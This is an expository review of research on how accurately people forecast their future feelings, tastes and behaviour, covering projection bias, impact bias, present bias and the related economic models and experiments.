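# How accurately people predict their own future preferences and values

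## What it means to predict one's own preferences accurately

Whether a decision turns out well often depends on what the person will want later. Suppose a woman of thirty sells her city flat and buys a country house that she viewed on a warm afternoon in May. She will live there through twenty winters, and the value of the purchase depends largely on what she will enjoy, care about and do with her days at forty or fifty, which she has to guess. Smaller decisions also require such guesses. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) mentions people who plan a summer holiday in winter, or who order a whole meal before they know how hungry they will be at the end of it. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how accurate such guesses are, and the first difficulty is defining accuracy.

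### Feelings, tastes, values and behaviour

The buyer's guess has several parts, and she can get one right and another wrong.

A home buyer may be predicting her feelings. Psychologists call a prediction of how one will feel at a later time, or after an event, an affective forecast. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide it into four parts: whether the feeling will be pleasant or unpleasant, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be, and how long it will last. The buyer may know that moving day will please her but not whether the pleasure will last a month or five years. Wilson and Gilbert also hold that many predictions about events stand in for predictions about feelings, so someone who wonders whether she will marry mostly wants to know how happy she will be. That seems too strong, because people also want to keep promises and bring up children well, whether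 or not it makes them happier.

A person's tastes are their likes and dislikes, such as whether they prefer quiet or bustle, gardening or restaurants. Unlike a passing feeling, a taste is a standing tendency to enjoy one thing more than another. Tastes still change, sometimes within hours. Loewenstein and his co-authors list habit, mood, social influence, aging and changes in surroundings among the causes.

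*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) distinguishes values, which are a person's ideals and principles, from preferences, which are likes and dislikes. A person may value security most at thirty and success most at forty-five. Values can conflict with preferences. For example, someone who gives up meat on principle may still like the smell of bacon for the rest of her life.

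The last kind of prediction is about behaviour, such as whether she will drive into town every week to see her friends, as she now intends. These predictions are the easiest to check because other people can observe what she does. Researchers writing in The Psychologist describe one way to check them, which is to ask people whether they would give to charity or vote, then put a comparable group in the actual situation and count how many do. But what people do depends on money, time and self-control as well as on what they like or value, so they can be wrong about their future behaviour without being wrong about their future tastes.

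### Four named errors

Projection bias is overestimating how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change, whether it takes hours, as when a hungry person eats, or years, as when someone gets used to a chronic illness.

Impact bias is the error of overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert apply the term to feelings from a few seconds to several years after the event.

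The end-of-history illusion is the tendency of people to expect to change less in the future than they changed in the past, or less than they will actually change. Quoidbach and colleagues introduced the term for personality and values as well as preferences, and they asked people about change over a decade.

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to reverse their plans when the moment comes. People who are naive about their present bias do not foresee these reversals, so they mispredict their own behaviour, typically over hours to months.

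Early work on impact bias called it "durability bias". *Affective forecasting* (2022), a report by the wellbeing research organisation Happier Lives Institute, still lists that term in its glossary, for overpredicting how long a feeling will last. Wilson and Gilbert came to find the word misleading. For example, a football fan might expect to be very happy the day after a win but be only fairly happy. He may have overestimated his joy at the final whistle, or predicted that correctly but underestimated how fast it would fade. A single measurement the next day cannot distinguish between these errors, and "impact bias" covers both.

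Present bias is not in itself a forecasting error. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) call a person sophisticated if she is aware of how her preferences will shift, and partially naive if she is only partly aware of it. A sophisticated house buyer who knows that she will never dig the vegetable bed, however keen she is in May, has predicted herself correctly. Projection bias, by contrast, always involves a misprediction. Loewenstein and colleagues think it makes little sense to suppose that a person is fully aware of this error as she makes it, though they accept that a shopper may know in general that she buys too much when hungry and still do it on the day.

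Projection bias and naivety can look identical to an observer. Loewenstein and colleagues imagine a stressed student who takes up smoking and plans to quit at graduation, but doesn't. She may have underestimated how strong the craving would become, which is projection bias. Or she may have foreseen the craving correctly but wrongly assumed she would put up with the discomfort of quitting, which is naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists tend to attribute behaviour to present bias when another cause, such as projection bias, is more likely.

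### Bias, random error and ranking

The error in a forecast is the forecast minus the actual outcome. Bias is a nonzero average error over many forecasts, which occurs because people tend to miss in the same direction. Random error is the scatter around that average, as when one buyer expects too much of her new house and her neighbour expects too little of his. All four named errors are claims about bias.

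The difference between systematic and random error matters to anyone who wants to forecast better. If buyers overrate their happiness after a move by ten points on average, a buyer can subtract ten points from her own forecast, and buyers who do so will be right on average. Their individual forecasts will still contain random error, which a buyer can reduce only by learning more about herself or the house.

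Predictions can also be judged on absolute or relative accuracy. Absolute accuracy is how close a prediction comes to the level later reported. Relative accuracy is whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes, across people or across occasions. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that forecasts and outcomes rise together perfectly. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla forecast their happiness at 80, 70 and 60 on a 100-point scale. The table shows two possible sets of outcomes.

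| | Forecast | Later report if all three forecast too high | Error | Later report if the order is reversed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 60 | +20 | 60 | +20 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | +20 | 70 | 0 |
| Carla | 60 | 40 | +20 | 80 | −20 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | +20 | 70 | 0 |

If they later report 60, 50 and 40, each forecast was 20 points too high, so absolute accuracy is poor and the forecasts are biased upward. But Anna was the happiest and Carla the least happy, as they had expected, and the correlation is 1. If they instead report 60, 70 and 80, the average error is zero and the group has no bias, but the ranking is reversed and the correlation is −1. A study that published only the average error would make these reversed forecasts look perfectly accurate.

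Even specialists get this wrong. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* describes the correlation as showing whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate their feelings. It cannot show this, because adding ten points to every forecast in the table would leave both correlations unchanged.

Ranking across people has practical uses. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologist Samuel Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic. The clinic might know that clients generally take a positive result less badly than they feared, but to assign its counsellors well, it needs to know which clients will take it worst. Clients' forecasts can identify them even if every forecast is too gloomy.

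Relative accuracy also applies to one person on different occasions. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, imagine someone whose positive feeling is usually 50 out of 100, who forecasts 80 for a given day and then reports 60. Her forecast was 20 points too high, but she correctly predicted that the day would be better than usual. This skill is separate from the one in the table, because people might know very well which of them are cheerful by temperament without being able to predict which of their own days will be good.

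Someone choosing between options can still choose correctly if she misjudges them all by the same amount. Say the house buyer would actually be at 60 if she stayed in her flat and at 55 in the country. If she overrates both by 20 points, she compares 80 with 75 and rightly stays in her flat. If she overrates the house by 20 and the flat by only 5, her total error is smaller, but she compares 75 with 65 and buys the wrong home. The size of an error matters even when it is the same for both homes if she has to decide how much to pay.

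### Change is not error

A change of preference is not in itself a mistake. If the buyer expects to love the garden for five years and then tire of it, and does, her forecast was correct, and she could have planned for the change by renting. Her forecast would be wrong if she never tired of the garden, even though her taste had stayed the same. Loewenstein and colleagues make this distinction in their theory, which covers only how far people underestimate whatever change occurs, not how tastes change.

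Unexpected circumstances also cause errors. If a motorway opens beside the garden, the buyer's disappointment is poor evidence about her self-knowledge, because she was predicting how she would feel in a quiet house. Researchers try to exclude such cases. In one study, Moeck and colleagues asked people each morning about the event they least looked forward to, and discarded the evening report if the event had clearly not happened.

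A point forecast is a single best guess, and it does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 40 per cent chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess for each one is "the same", but she should expect two of the five to change. The writer David Berreby reported that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to some of the end-of-history questions because someone who answers "no change" to every item may still expect plenty of change overall.

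### What to check the forecast against

Every study needs a measure of how the person's preferences turned out. Researchers mostly use a later report, a later choice or a memory, and all of these have faults.

The most direct way to check a forecast is to ask the same question again later, but the answer depends on when and how the researcher asks. People can rate a feeling as they have it or look back on it in the evening, and the two ratings can differ enough to change whether the forecast counts as accurate. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections both draw on memory, which would make them agree with each other more than either agrees with ratings made in the moment. A dialysis patient who rates his quality of life 0.8 out of 1 may also mean something different by 0.8 than a healthy person who imagines being on dialysis. Finally, a forecast can influence its own outcome,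 since people may act to make it come true. Moeck and colleagues asked people the evening before to forecast their general mood, partly to prevent this.

Wilson and Gilbert defend self-reports, arguing that the scales have a good record of reliability and allow a close comparison of predicted and actual ratings. They also describe a check that does not rely on ratings. In an experiment with a simulated dating game, some participants chose in advance what dose of a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug they would want if they lost, and others chose their dose after losing.

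Choices avoid the problem of scales and often involve real money, but the same choice can follow from accurate or inaccurate self-prediction. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of people who keep buying snacks in small packets when large ones would be cheaper. They may be protecting themselves because they correctly predict that they would finish a large packet in one evening, or they may wrongly expect each time that they won't want much at home. Present bias adds another difficulty, because someone who planned to exercise may prefer to stay on the sofa when the time comes, and researchers have to decide which preference counts as the true one. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which gives the present moment no extra weight, but this is a judgement about welfare that records of choices cannot settle.

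Memory is the easiest standard to check predictions against, because researchers don't have to wait. To study change over a decade, Quoidbach and colleagues compared the predictions of people of a given age with the recollections of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds. If the older group exaggerates how much it has changed, the younger group will seem to underestimate change even when its predictions are sound. Christian Jarrett raised this doubt in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), on the British Psychological Society's website, and asked for data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had seen the problem, and in part of their work they asked about things that are hard to misremember, such as the name of one's best friend ten years ago. Even when memories are accurate, the comparison is weakened because the two groups are different people,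 born ten years apart.

Each kind of study avoids some of these problems but not others. A formal model can show exactly what behaviour a given error would produce, but not whether anyone makes the error. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can decide who is hungry and who has eaten, though most cover only hours or weeks. Market records cover many people spending their own money, but analysts must infer what people expected from what they bought. When the same person forecasts her feelings and later reports them, researchers can measure the error directly, within the limits of the scale. Surveys of expected and remembered change cover decades in a single sitting but rely on memory. Panel studies, which measure the same people repeatedly, record change as it happens, including individual changes that cancel out in a group's average, but they can test self-prediction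 only if someone asked for forecasts at the start. Studies of patients cover very serious decisions, but people who have died or become too ill to answer are missing from the later interviews. Follow-ups of irreversible choices can count how many people regret what they did, but cannot show how the same people would have felt had they chosen otherwise. Machine prediction tests how well a program can predict people's later lives from earlier records, which provides a comparison for human forecasts. A poor result may mean that lives are hard to predict, or only that the records left out what mattered.

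## Formal models of projection bias and naivety about self-control

Economists model projection bias and naivety about present bias with short formulas, each with a parameter for the size of the error. They use these formulas to predict what a person who makes the error would buy, save and put off.

### Projection bias as a weighted average

Loewenstein and colleagues write u(c, s) for the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c while she is in state s. The state covers everything except current consumption that affects her tastes, such as hunger, mood, addiction or the standard of living she has grown used to. Suppose she is now in state s′ and wants to predict how much she will enjoy c later, when her state will be s. Her prediction, ũ(c, s | s′), is

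ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

In a simple model of projection bias, a person's prediction of how much she will value consuming c in the future is a weighted average of its actual value to her then and the value it would have in her present state. The weight on her present state, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects to have exactly the tastes she has today.

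Suppose a snack is worth 10 to someone when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. She is hungry now, has an α of 0.5, and is ordering for a time when she will be full. She predicts that the snack will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so she pays 5 for something worth 2 and loses 3. If she instead orders while full for a time when she will be hungry, she again predicts 6 and turns the snack down at a price of 7, although it would have been worth 10.

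She knows all along that she will be full, and misjudges only how fullness will affect her appetite. Loewenstein and colleagues note that it would make essentially no difference to assume instead that she underestimates how full she will be.

Assuming a single α for every state is crude, because it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore also give a version with a separate α for each kind of state, and a more general one in which hungry people can be worse at imagining fullness than full people are at imagining hunger. A harder problem in testing the theory is that it makes no predictions until the researcher specifies how tastes really change. If the researcher gets this wrong, the estimate of α will be wrong too.

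### Buying things that last

Projection bias can make a single purchase look too good or too bad, but over time it leads people to buy too many durable goods. Suppose a tent will last for ten trips on fixed dates. A camper's enthusiasm varies, so she would value a trip at 8 on one day in ten, at 0 on one day in ten, and at 4 on the rest. The average is 4, so the tent is worth 40 to her. It costs 50, so she should not buy it.

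With an α of 0.5, she correctly predicts 40 on an ordinary day and doesn't buy the tent. On a keen day she averages the true 40 with the 80 that ten trips would bring if she always felt this keen, predicts 60, and buys it. The chance of this mistake is 10 per cent if she visits the shop once, but 88 per cent if she visits on twenty separate days, because a single keen day is enough.

The opposite mistake, failing to buy, is easier to repair. At a price of 30 the tent would be a good buy, but on a day when she doesn't feel like camping, she predicts it will be worth only 20 to her and refuses. She can come back tomorrow, whereas a buyer usually cannot undo a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues use this asymmetry to show that, given enough chances, everyone who should buy does, and so do some people who shouldn't.

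If she will enjoy the tent less each year as the novelty fades, but partly projects her enjoyment of the first trip onto later ones, she will also overvalue the tent, even on an average day.

Shops can profit from both errors by exciting customers and making it easy to buy on the spot. Laws that let buyers cancel within a few days counter this tactic. In an earlier draft of their paper, Loewenstein and colleagues argue that a compulsory wait would prevent some mistaken purchases and give dealers less reason to excite customers. But a few days are only long enough for a mood to pass, and do little for a buyer who has failed to foresee that she will be bored with her tent in two years.

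In theory, projection bias also magnifies the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Suppose a mug gives its owner a benefit of μ in each of two periods. Getting the mug also brings a pleasure G, and giving it up brings a larger pain L, but both feelings are gone by the second period. A buyer should pay up to 2μ + G, and an owner should ask for at least 2μ + L. Under projection bias, each expects a share α of the feeling to last into the second period, so the prices become 2μ + (1 + α)G and 2μ + (1 + α)L. This multiplies the gap between the two prices by 1 + α. In a second-hand market, prices rise and fewer objects are sold.

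### Getting used to a higher standard of living

Loewenstein and colleagues model saving with a person who divides a fixed lifetime income over the years of her life. Her enjoyment in any year depends on how far her spending exceeds her habit, the level she has grown used to, which drifts towards her recent spending. If she spends more this year, any given amount will please her less next year, and each extra pound will matter more to her.

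If her habit starts low enough, the best plan is to spend modestly at first and a little more every year. Projection bias makes her underestimate both effects. She expects to remain almost as easy to please as she is now and sees too little reason to hold back, so she plans to spend too much early in life.

She may not even keep to this plan. After a year of spending above her old habit, she finds that extra money is worth more to her than she expected. The change is greatest for the early years, when she had planned to spend least, so she spends more this year and saves less than she intended. Loewenstein and colleagues prove this for a life of three periods, on the common assumption that the value of extra spending falls steeply at first and then more gently, and they conjecture that it holds for longer lives. They think poor self-control, rather than this effect, is the main reason people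 save less than they plan to.

Loewenstein and colleagues give an extreme numerical example of how the revisions add up. A woman with an α of 1 will live for 60 more years, earns $1,000 a year while working, and enjoys a fixed benefit from each year of retirement. At first she plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later she is used to spending $450, and plans to work for 29 years in total and spend $484 a year. The year after that, she plans to work for 30 years in total and spend $501 a year. She ends up working all 60 years. They caution that the argument assumes people get used to spending but not to leisure.

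Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias makes people abandon their plans only when they misjudge how much they will want one option over another. For example, a student who plans to quit smoking at graduation may badly underestimate the harm to her health and end up worse off than she expected. She will still quit on time if she has correctly predicted how much she will crave a cigarette.

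### Present bias and what people expect of themselves

The usual formula for present bias gives the value of a stream of experiences as seen from time t:

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + …]

Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits the quasi-hyperbolic model to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of an experience a little for each further period of delay. The factor β reduces the value of everything that does not happen now by the same proportion, so a β below 1 means extra weight on the present. When someone compares two future dates, β multiplies both and does not affect which one they prefer.

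Economists need β because δ alone cannot describe everyday impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a man who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If δ were the only cause, that 1 per cent would compound daily, and he would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate the resulting change of mind with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off. If δ is 1, a person with a β below 0.875 would put it off, because eight hours times β is then less than seven.

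Economists write β̂ for the β that a person believes she will have later, so her forecasting error is the gap between β̂ and β. A sophisticated person's β̂ equals her β, and a fully naive person's is 1 because she expects to have no present bias. The 1999 paper deals almost entirely with these extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* allows for partial naivety, in which β̂ lies between β and 1.

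Suppose exercise requires immediate effort valued at −6 and brings later health benefits valued at 8. A woman has a β of 0.7, and δ is 1. On the day before, both the effort and the benefits are in the future, so exercising is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and she plans to do it. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and is not discounted, so exercising is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and she stays at home. The day before, she predicts that she will exercise if β̂ × 8 exceeds 6, so she predicts wrongly if her β̂ is above 0.75.

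| | β̂ | What she expects going to be worth on the day | Her prediction | Would she pay to commit herself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully naive | 1 | +2 | Goes | No |
| Partially naive | 0.8 | +0.4 | Goes | No |
| Partially naive | 0.72 | −0.24 | Stays at home | Yes |
| Sophisticated | 0.7 | −0.4 | Stays at home | Yes |

All four women have the same β and stay at home. The one with a β̂ of 0.72 predicts her behaviour correctly even though she is slightly wrong about her β, so a correct prediction does not prove full sophistication.

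Her small error matters once she tries to commit herself. The day before, the sophisticated woman would give up as much as 1.4 to be certain of going. She might agree to a penalty for staying at home, knowing that it must exceed 0.4 to work. The woman with a β̂ of 0.72 thinks a penalty above 0.24 is enough, so she agrees to one of 0.3. On the day, going feels like a loss of 0.4, so she stays at home and takes the smaller penalty. This leaves her worse off than if she had made no commitment.

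### Plans, delays and deadlines

The same errors produce procrastination when a task can wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. Without present bias, he would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the worst film.

If his β is 0.5 and he is naive, he compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and decides to write the report next week. On the second Saturday he compares 5 with half of 8 and puts it off again. On the third he compares 8 with half of 13 and puts it off once more, so he misses the best film. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would put the report off on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday he therefore compares 5 with half of 13 and writes the report that day. A partially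 naive man with a β̂ of 0.8 also waits until the last Saturday.

Suppose his employer offers, before the month begins, a deadline after the first Saturday. The naive man would pay nothing for it, even though it would save him 10, because he already expects to write the report that day. The sophisticated man would pay for it, although it would save him only 2. Demand for deadlines is therefore a poor guide to who needs them. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that procrastination may help explain why employers punish lateness much more harshly after a set date, even when each day of delay does them the same harm, though they acknowledge there may be other explanations.

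In another of their examples, self-knowledge leaves the same man worse off. He has a coupon for one film. If he is naive, he waits until the third Saturday and sees the film worth 8. If he is sophisticated, he knows he would give in on the third Saturday, so he sees no point in waiting on the second, and therefore none in waiting on the first. He uses the coupon on the first Saturday, for the film worth 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the many small losses from a slight present bias can add up to great harm, for naive people when the cost of acting is immediate and for sophisticated people when the reward is immediate.

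Having more options can also make a person worse off. According to *Choice and Procrastination*, she may pass up a good option because she plans to complete a better one, and then never do it. For instance, someone could move her savings to a decent account this afternoon, but she plans to find the best account next weekend instead, and keeps putting it off every weekend after that. For this reason, people may procrastinate more over important goals than trivial ones.

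Freeman shows that an option a person never uses can reveal whether they are naive or sophisticated, because adding it can make a naive person finish a task later and a sophisticated person finish it earlier. The cinema examples show both effects. If the naive man with the report could not work on the second Saturday, he would compare 3 with half of 8 and write the report at once. When he can work that day, he plans to, but puts it off and finishes on the last Saturday. If there were no third film, the sophisticated man with the coupon would wait for the best one. When the third film is available, he uses his coupon on the first film and never sees the third.

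### Telling the errors apart

Projection bias can also produce the skipped exercise session. Suppose a woman has no present bias but has an α of 0.5. Exercise still returns 8, and the effort costs her 4 when she feels lively and 9 when she is tired. On Sunday, when she feels lively, she plans a session for Thursday evening, when she knows she will be tired. She predicts a cost of 6.5 and expects to go. On Thursday the cost is 9, and she stays at home. Her observed behavior is the same as that of the naive woman with a β of 0.7, who also planned to go, paid for no commitment, and did not go.

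Yet they need opposite remedies. By the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin favour, the present-biased woman should have gone to the session as planned, so a large enough penalty for skipping would help her. The woman with projection bias was right to skip the session because her mistake was planning it, and a penalty that got her to the gym would leave her worse off by 1 each time.

The most direct way to distinguish the errors is to vary how people feel when they make the plan. If the woman with projection bias planned on a tired evening, she would correctly expect a cost of 9 and not sign up. In the standard model of naivety, β̂ does not depend on mood, so a naive person would plan to go whether or not she was tired. Loewenstein and colleagues propose comparing groups who choose for the same future date but are in different circumstances when they choose. A difference between the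 groups points to projection bias if they have the same information.

Naive people always overestimate how patient they will be, whereas people with projection bias err in either direction, depending on their current state. Loewenstein and colleagues apply this to smokers in their earlier draft. They predict that smokers will try to quit on days when the craving is weak and fail when it returns, and will be discouraged from trying on days when it is strong. A smoker who is only naive about present bias would keep planning to quit soon, however strong today's craving was.

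The present-bias parameter β affects a choice only if some cost or benefit is immediate. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore argue that projection bias is the bigger problem for durable goods, whose benefits lie mostly in the future, while present bias better explains eating too many crisps one packet at a time. But projection bias cannot explain why someone puts off the same small chore every week when her feelings about it have not changed. Loewenstein and colleagues concede that it also does not explain why people are slow to cancel gym memberships that renew automatically.

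Paying for a commitment suggests some sophistication about self-control, since a fully naive person would see no reason to do it, but people may also commit for other reasons. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that accounts and investments that lock money away often pay more, so a naive saver who doesn't expect to want the money soon may choose one for the return. People who know in general that they are prone to projection bias may also restrict themselves, for example with a rule never to buy a car on the first visit to a dealer.

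To separate β from δ, researchers need each person to make some choices between now and later and others between two later dates. To estimate β̂, they also need to know what people expect of themselves, which they can learn by asking or by observing how people spend money based on those expectations. In 2015 O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote that clean data of this kind had proved hard to find, and that most studies could show only that people had some sophistication or some naivety, not how much.

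## Experiments that change people's state or make them commit to work

Hunger, tiredness and ownership can change within an hour, so researchers can use them to test projection bias quickly. They measure naivety by asking people to predict how much unpleasant work they will agree to do, and then letting them choose when the time comes.

### Hunger, ownership and craving

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They approached half straight after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and asked which snack they would like in a week's time. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. The researchers also told each person whether they would return after lunch or in the late afternoon, so people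 could foresee how hungry they would be. This made four groups of 50. A week later, the researchers came back at the promised time and let everyone choose again.

| When choosing ahead | When the snack arrived | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
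| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

The last column is calculated from the number of people who changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen's head counts differ slightly from their percentages. Based on the head counts, the advance figures would be 54 per cent in the second group and 44 per cent in the third.

The advance choices fit projection bias well. People allowed for their future hunger. Those who were sated when they chose were 30 percentage points more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they were going to be hungry when it arrived. But present hunger also affected their choices, when it should not have. Among people who would be hungry on the day, those who were hungry when they chose were 22 points more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who had just eaten. Among people who would be sated, the difference was 16 points. If these shares are a fair guide to appetite, the weight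 on the present state, α, is very roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

Hunger may not be the only cause, because Read and van Leeuwen varied it by time of day. People at half past four are also more tired than people who have just had lunch, and perhaps more bored.

On the day, people in all four groups switched towards unhealthy snacks, and projection bias cannot explain all of this. Of the 11 people who chose a healthy snack while hungry, for a time when they would again be hungry, 9 changed their minds, even though their appetite when they first chose could have told them what they would want. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to present bias, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. But nobody asked the employees what they expected to choose on the day, so they may have been naive, or they may have ordered an apple knowing that the chocolate would tempt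 them. Designs in which people choose once in advance and again on the day also face a more general objection. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* that Strack and Taubinsky have shown that people may reverse such choices because they have learned something in the meantime about their tastes or circumstances.

Ownership can change tastes even faster than hunger can. In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people foresee the endowment effect. They showed a mug to 27 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and 42 adults in evening classes at the University of Pittsburgh. About half of each class imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 sums between 25 cents and $10. Everyone then received a mug and made the same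 choices for real.

At Carnegie Mellon, people predicted on average that they would sell a mug for $3.73, but once they had it they wanted $5.40. Their classmates who had made no prediction wanted $6.46. At Pittsburgh the corresponding figures were $3.27, $4.56 and $4.98.

These participants lost nothing by predicting badly, so Loewenstein and Adler ran a second experiment with 106 students in executive classes at Northwestern University. Half of them had a 50 per cent chance of winning a mug and had to set a binding selling price before the coin toss. Their average price was $4.16. In the other half, people who had already won a mug wanted $5.96 for it, while people who had not won valued it at $4.05 when they chose between a mug and money. The people who priced the mug in advance therefore predicted almost none of the effect of owning it. After the toss, 17 of the 34 winners wished they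 had set a higher price, and 3 wished they had set a lower one.

The winners' revised price was still only $4.69 on average. Loewenstein and Adler think that people anchored on their first answer. If so, asking the same person twice understates the error. They do not show that the mug is worth $5.96 to its owner. According to *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, the usual explanation for the endowment effect is loss aversion, which means that people give more weight to losing an object than to gaining it. If owners exaggerate how much they would miss the mug, the lower price may be the better guide to their welfare, even though it poorly predicted what they would ask.

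In *Altered States* (2007), Badger and colleagues studied a far stronger state, craving in heroin-dependent patients who were taking buprenorphine, an opioid prescribed to treat addiction. The patients put a price on an extra dose that they would receive later. They valued it more highly before their regular dose, when they were craving, than after it, when the craving had passed. According to The Psychologist, patients who were craving put a median value of $75 on an extra dose available immediately. Badger and colleagues concluded that addicts underestimate the effects of deprivation when they are not deprived, and suggested that this may help explain why people try drugs they know are addictive.

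Withdrawal also makes people less patient. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, covers an experiment in which Giordano and colleagues tested 13 people with opioid dependence two hours after a dose of buprenorphine and again five days after one. In withdrawal, the participants gave much less weight to delayed money and delayed heroin. Impatience could therefore explain a high price for an immediate dose. But it should make a delayed dose less attractive, so it cannot explain why Badger and colleagues' patients valued the future dose more while craving. A better alternative explanation is that craving patients have just been reminded how bad the wait between doses can be, so they are better informed than they are an hour later. If so, the lower price is the mistaken one, as Badger and colleagues believe.

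Later research supports the assumption that craving changes what patients want. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, patients on methadone bid more for drug-related items when their craving was stronger.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, controlled their participants' state more closely. They had people do either 5 or 20 rounds of a tedious task, then asked how much more they would do for pay. Some of those who had done 5 rounds also predicted how willing they would be after 20, and overestimated by about 30 per cent. Other participants guessed how willing strangers would be, and were accurate on average when both people had done the same amount of work. But fresh participants overestimated the willingness of tired strangers by about 50 per cent, and tired participants underestimated that of fresh strangers by about 21 per cent.

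Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that about half of the fresh participants' error about strangers came from not knowing how unpleasant the task would become. Inexperience probably also accounts for part of the 30 per cent error participants made about themselves. It cannot explain the tired participants' error, because they had been fresh a short time before.

### Predicting how much one will work

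Researchers estimate β, which measures present bias, and β̂, the β that people expect to have later. To do this, they compare how much work people choose to do today, how much they choose for a later date, and how much they predict they will choose when that date arrives.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which Augenblick and Rabin translate into a present-bias parameter, β, of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people foresaw at most 24 per cent of their present bias, which implies a perceived β, or β̂, of at least 0.96. Another version of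 the abstract, on Rabin's website, gives 9 to 18 per cent, for a β̂ of about 0.97 to 0.98. The experiment also found projection bias, since people wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when asked just after a bout of work than just before it.

Fedyk found almost complete naivety in a similar online experiment, which Laibson (2018) summarised in a lecture. Her participants had a β of 0.82 but predicted 1.03 for themselves. Their prediction for other people, 0.87, was much more accurate. In Fedyk's classroom survey, students underestimated how late they would hand in an assignment but were much more accurate about their classmates.

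Cerrone and colleagues report the newest estimates, and their participants look far less naive. They recruited 138 people online, of whom 115 completed all three days of the study. Each day, participants chose how many tasks to do that day. On the first two days, they also chose how many to do on later days and predicted the choices they would make the following day. Each task paid between 1p and 9p. Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, a difference of 4.17 tasks. They predicted a difference of 3.09, about three-quarters of the actual shift.

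| Experiment | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | At least 0.96 |
| Fedyk | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

It is not clear why the results differ so much. Cerrone and colleagues criticise the two earlier experiments for assuming that people are equally biased, and equally naive, about work and money. But when they made the same assumption with their own data, β and β̂ moved closer together, which makes people look more sophisticated. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice, which probably encouraged them to stick to those predictions and would also make them look less naive. The most plausible explanation may be timing, since Cerrone's participants predicted only the next day's choices, shortly after making very similar ones. Nobody has yet run the same design over both a few days and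 several weeks.

Most of their predictions were also fairly close. Participants could choose to do between 3 and 13 jobs, and 87 per cent of predictions were within two jobs of the actual choice. Cerrone and colleagues paid only 20p for an accurate prediction, because with a larger reward people might have worked more just to make their prediction correct.

The strength of the present bias that people must predict depends on the reward. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), which pools 86 studies, puts β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards (a lower β means stronger present bias). Present bias for work is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. Experiments that use typing tasks may therefore understate the present bias of someone who plans to eat less.

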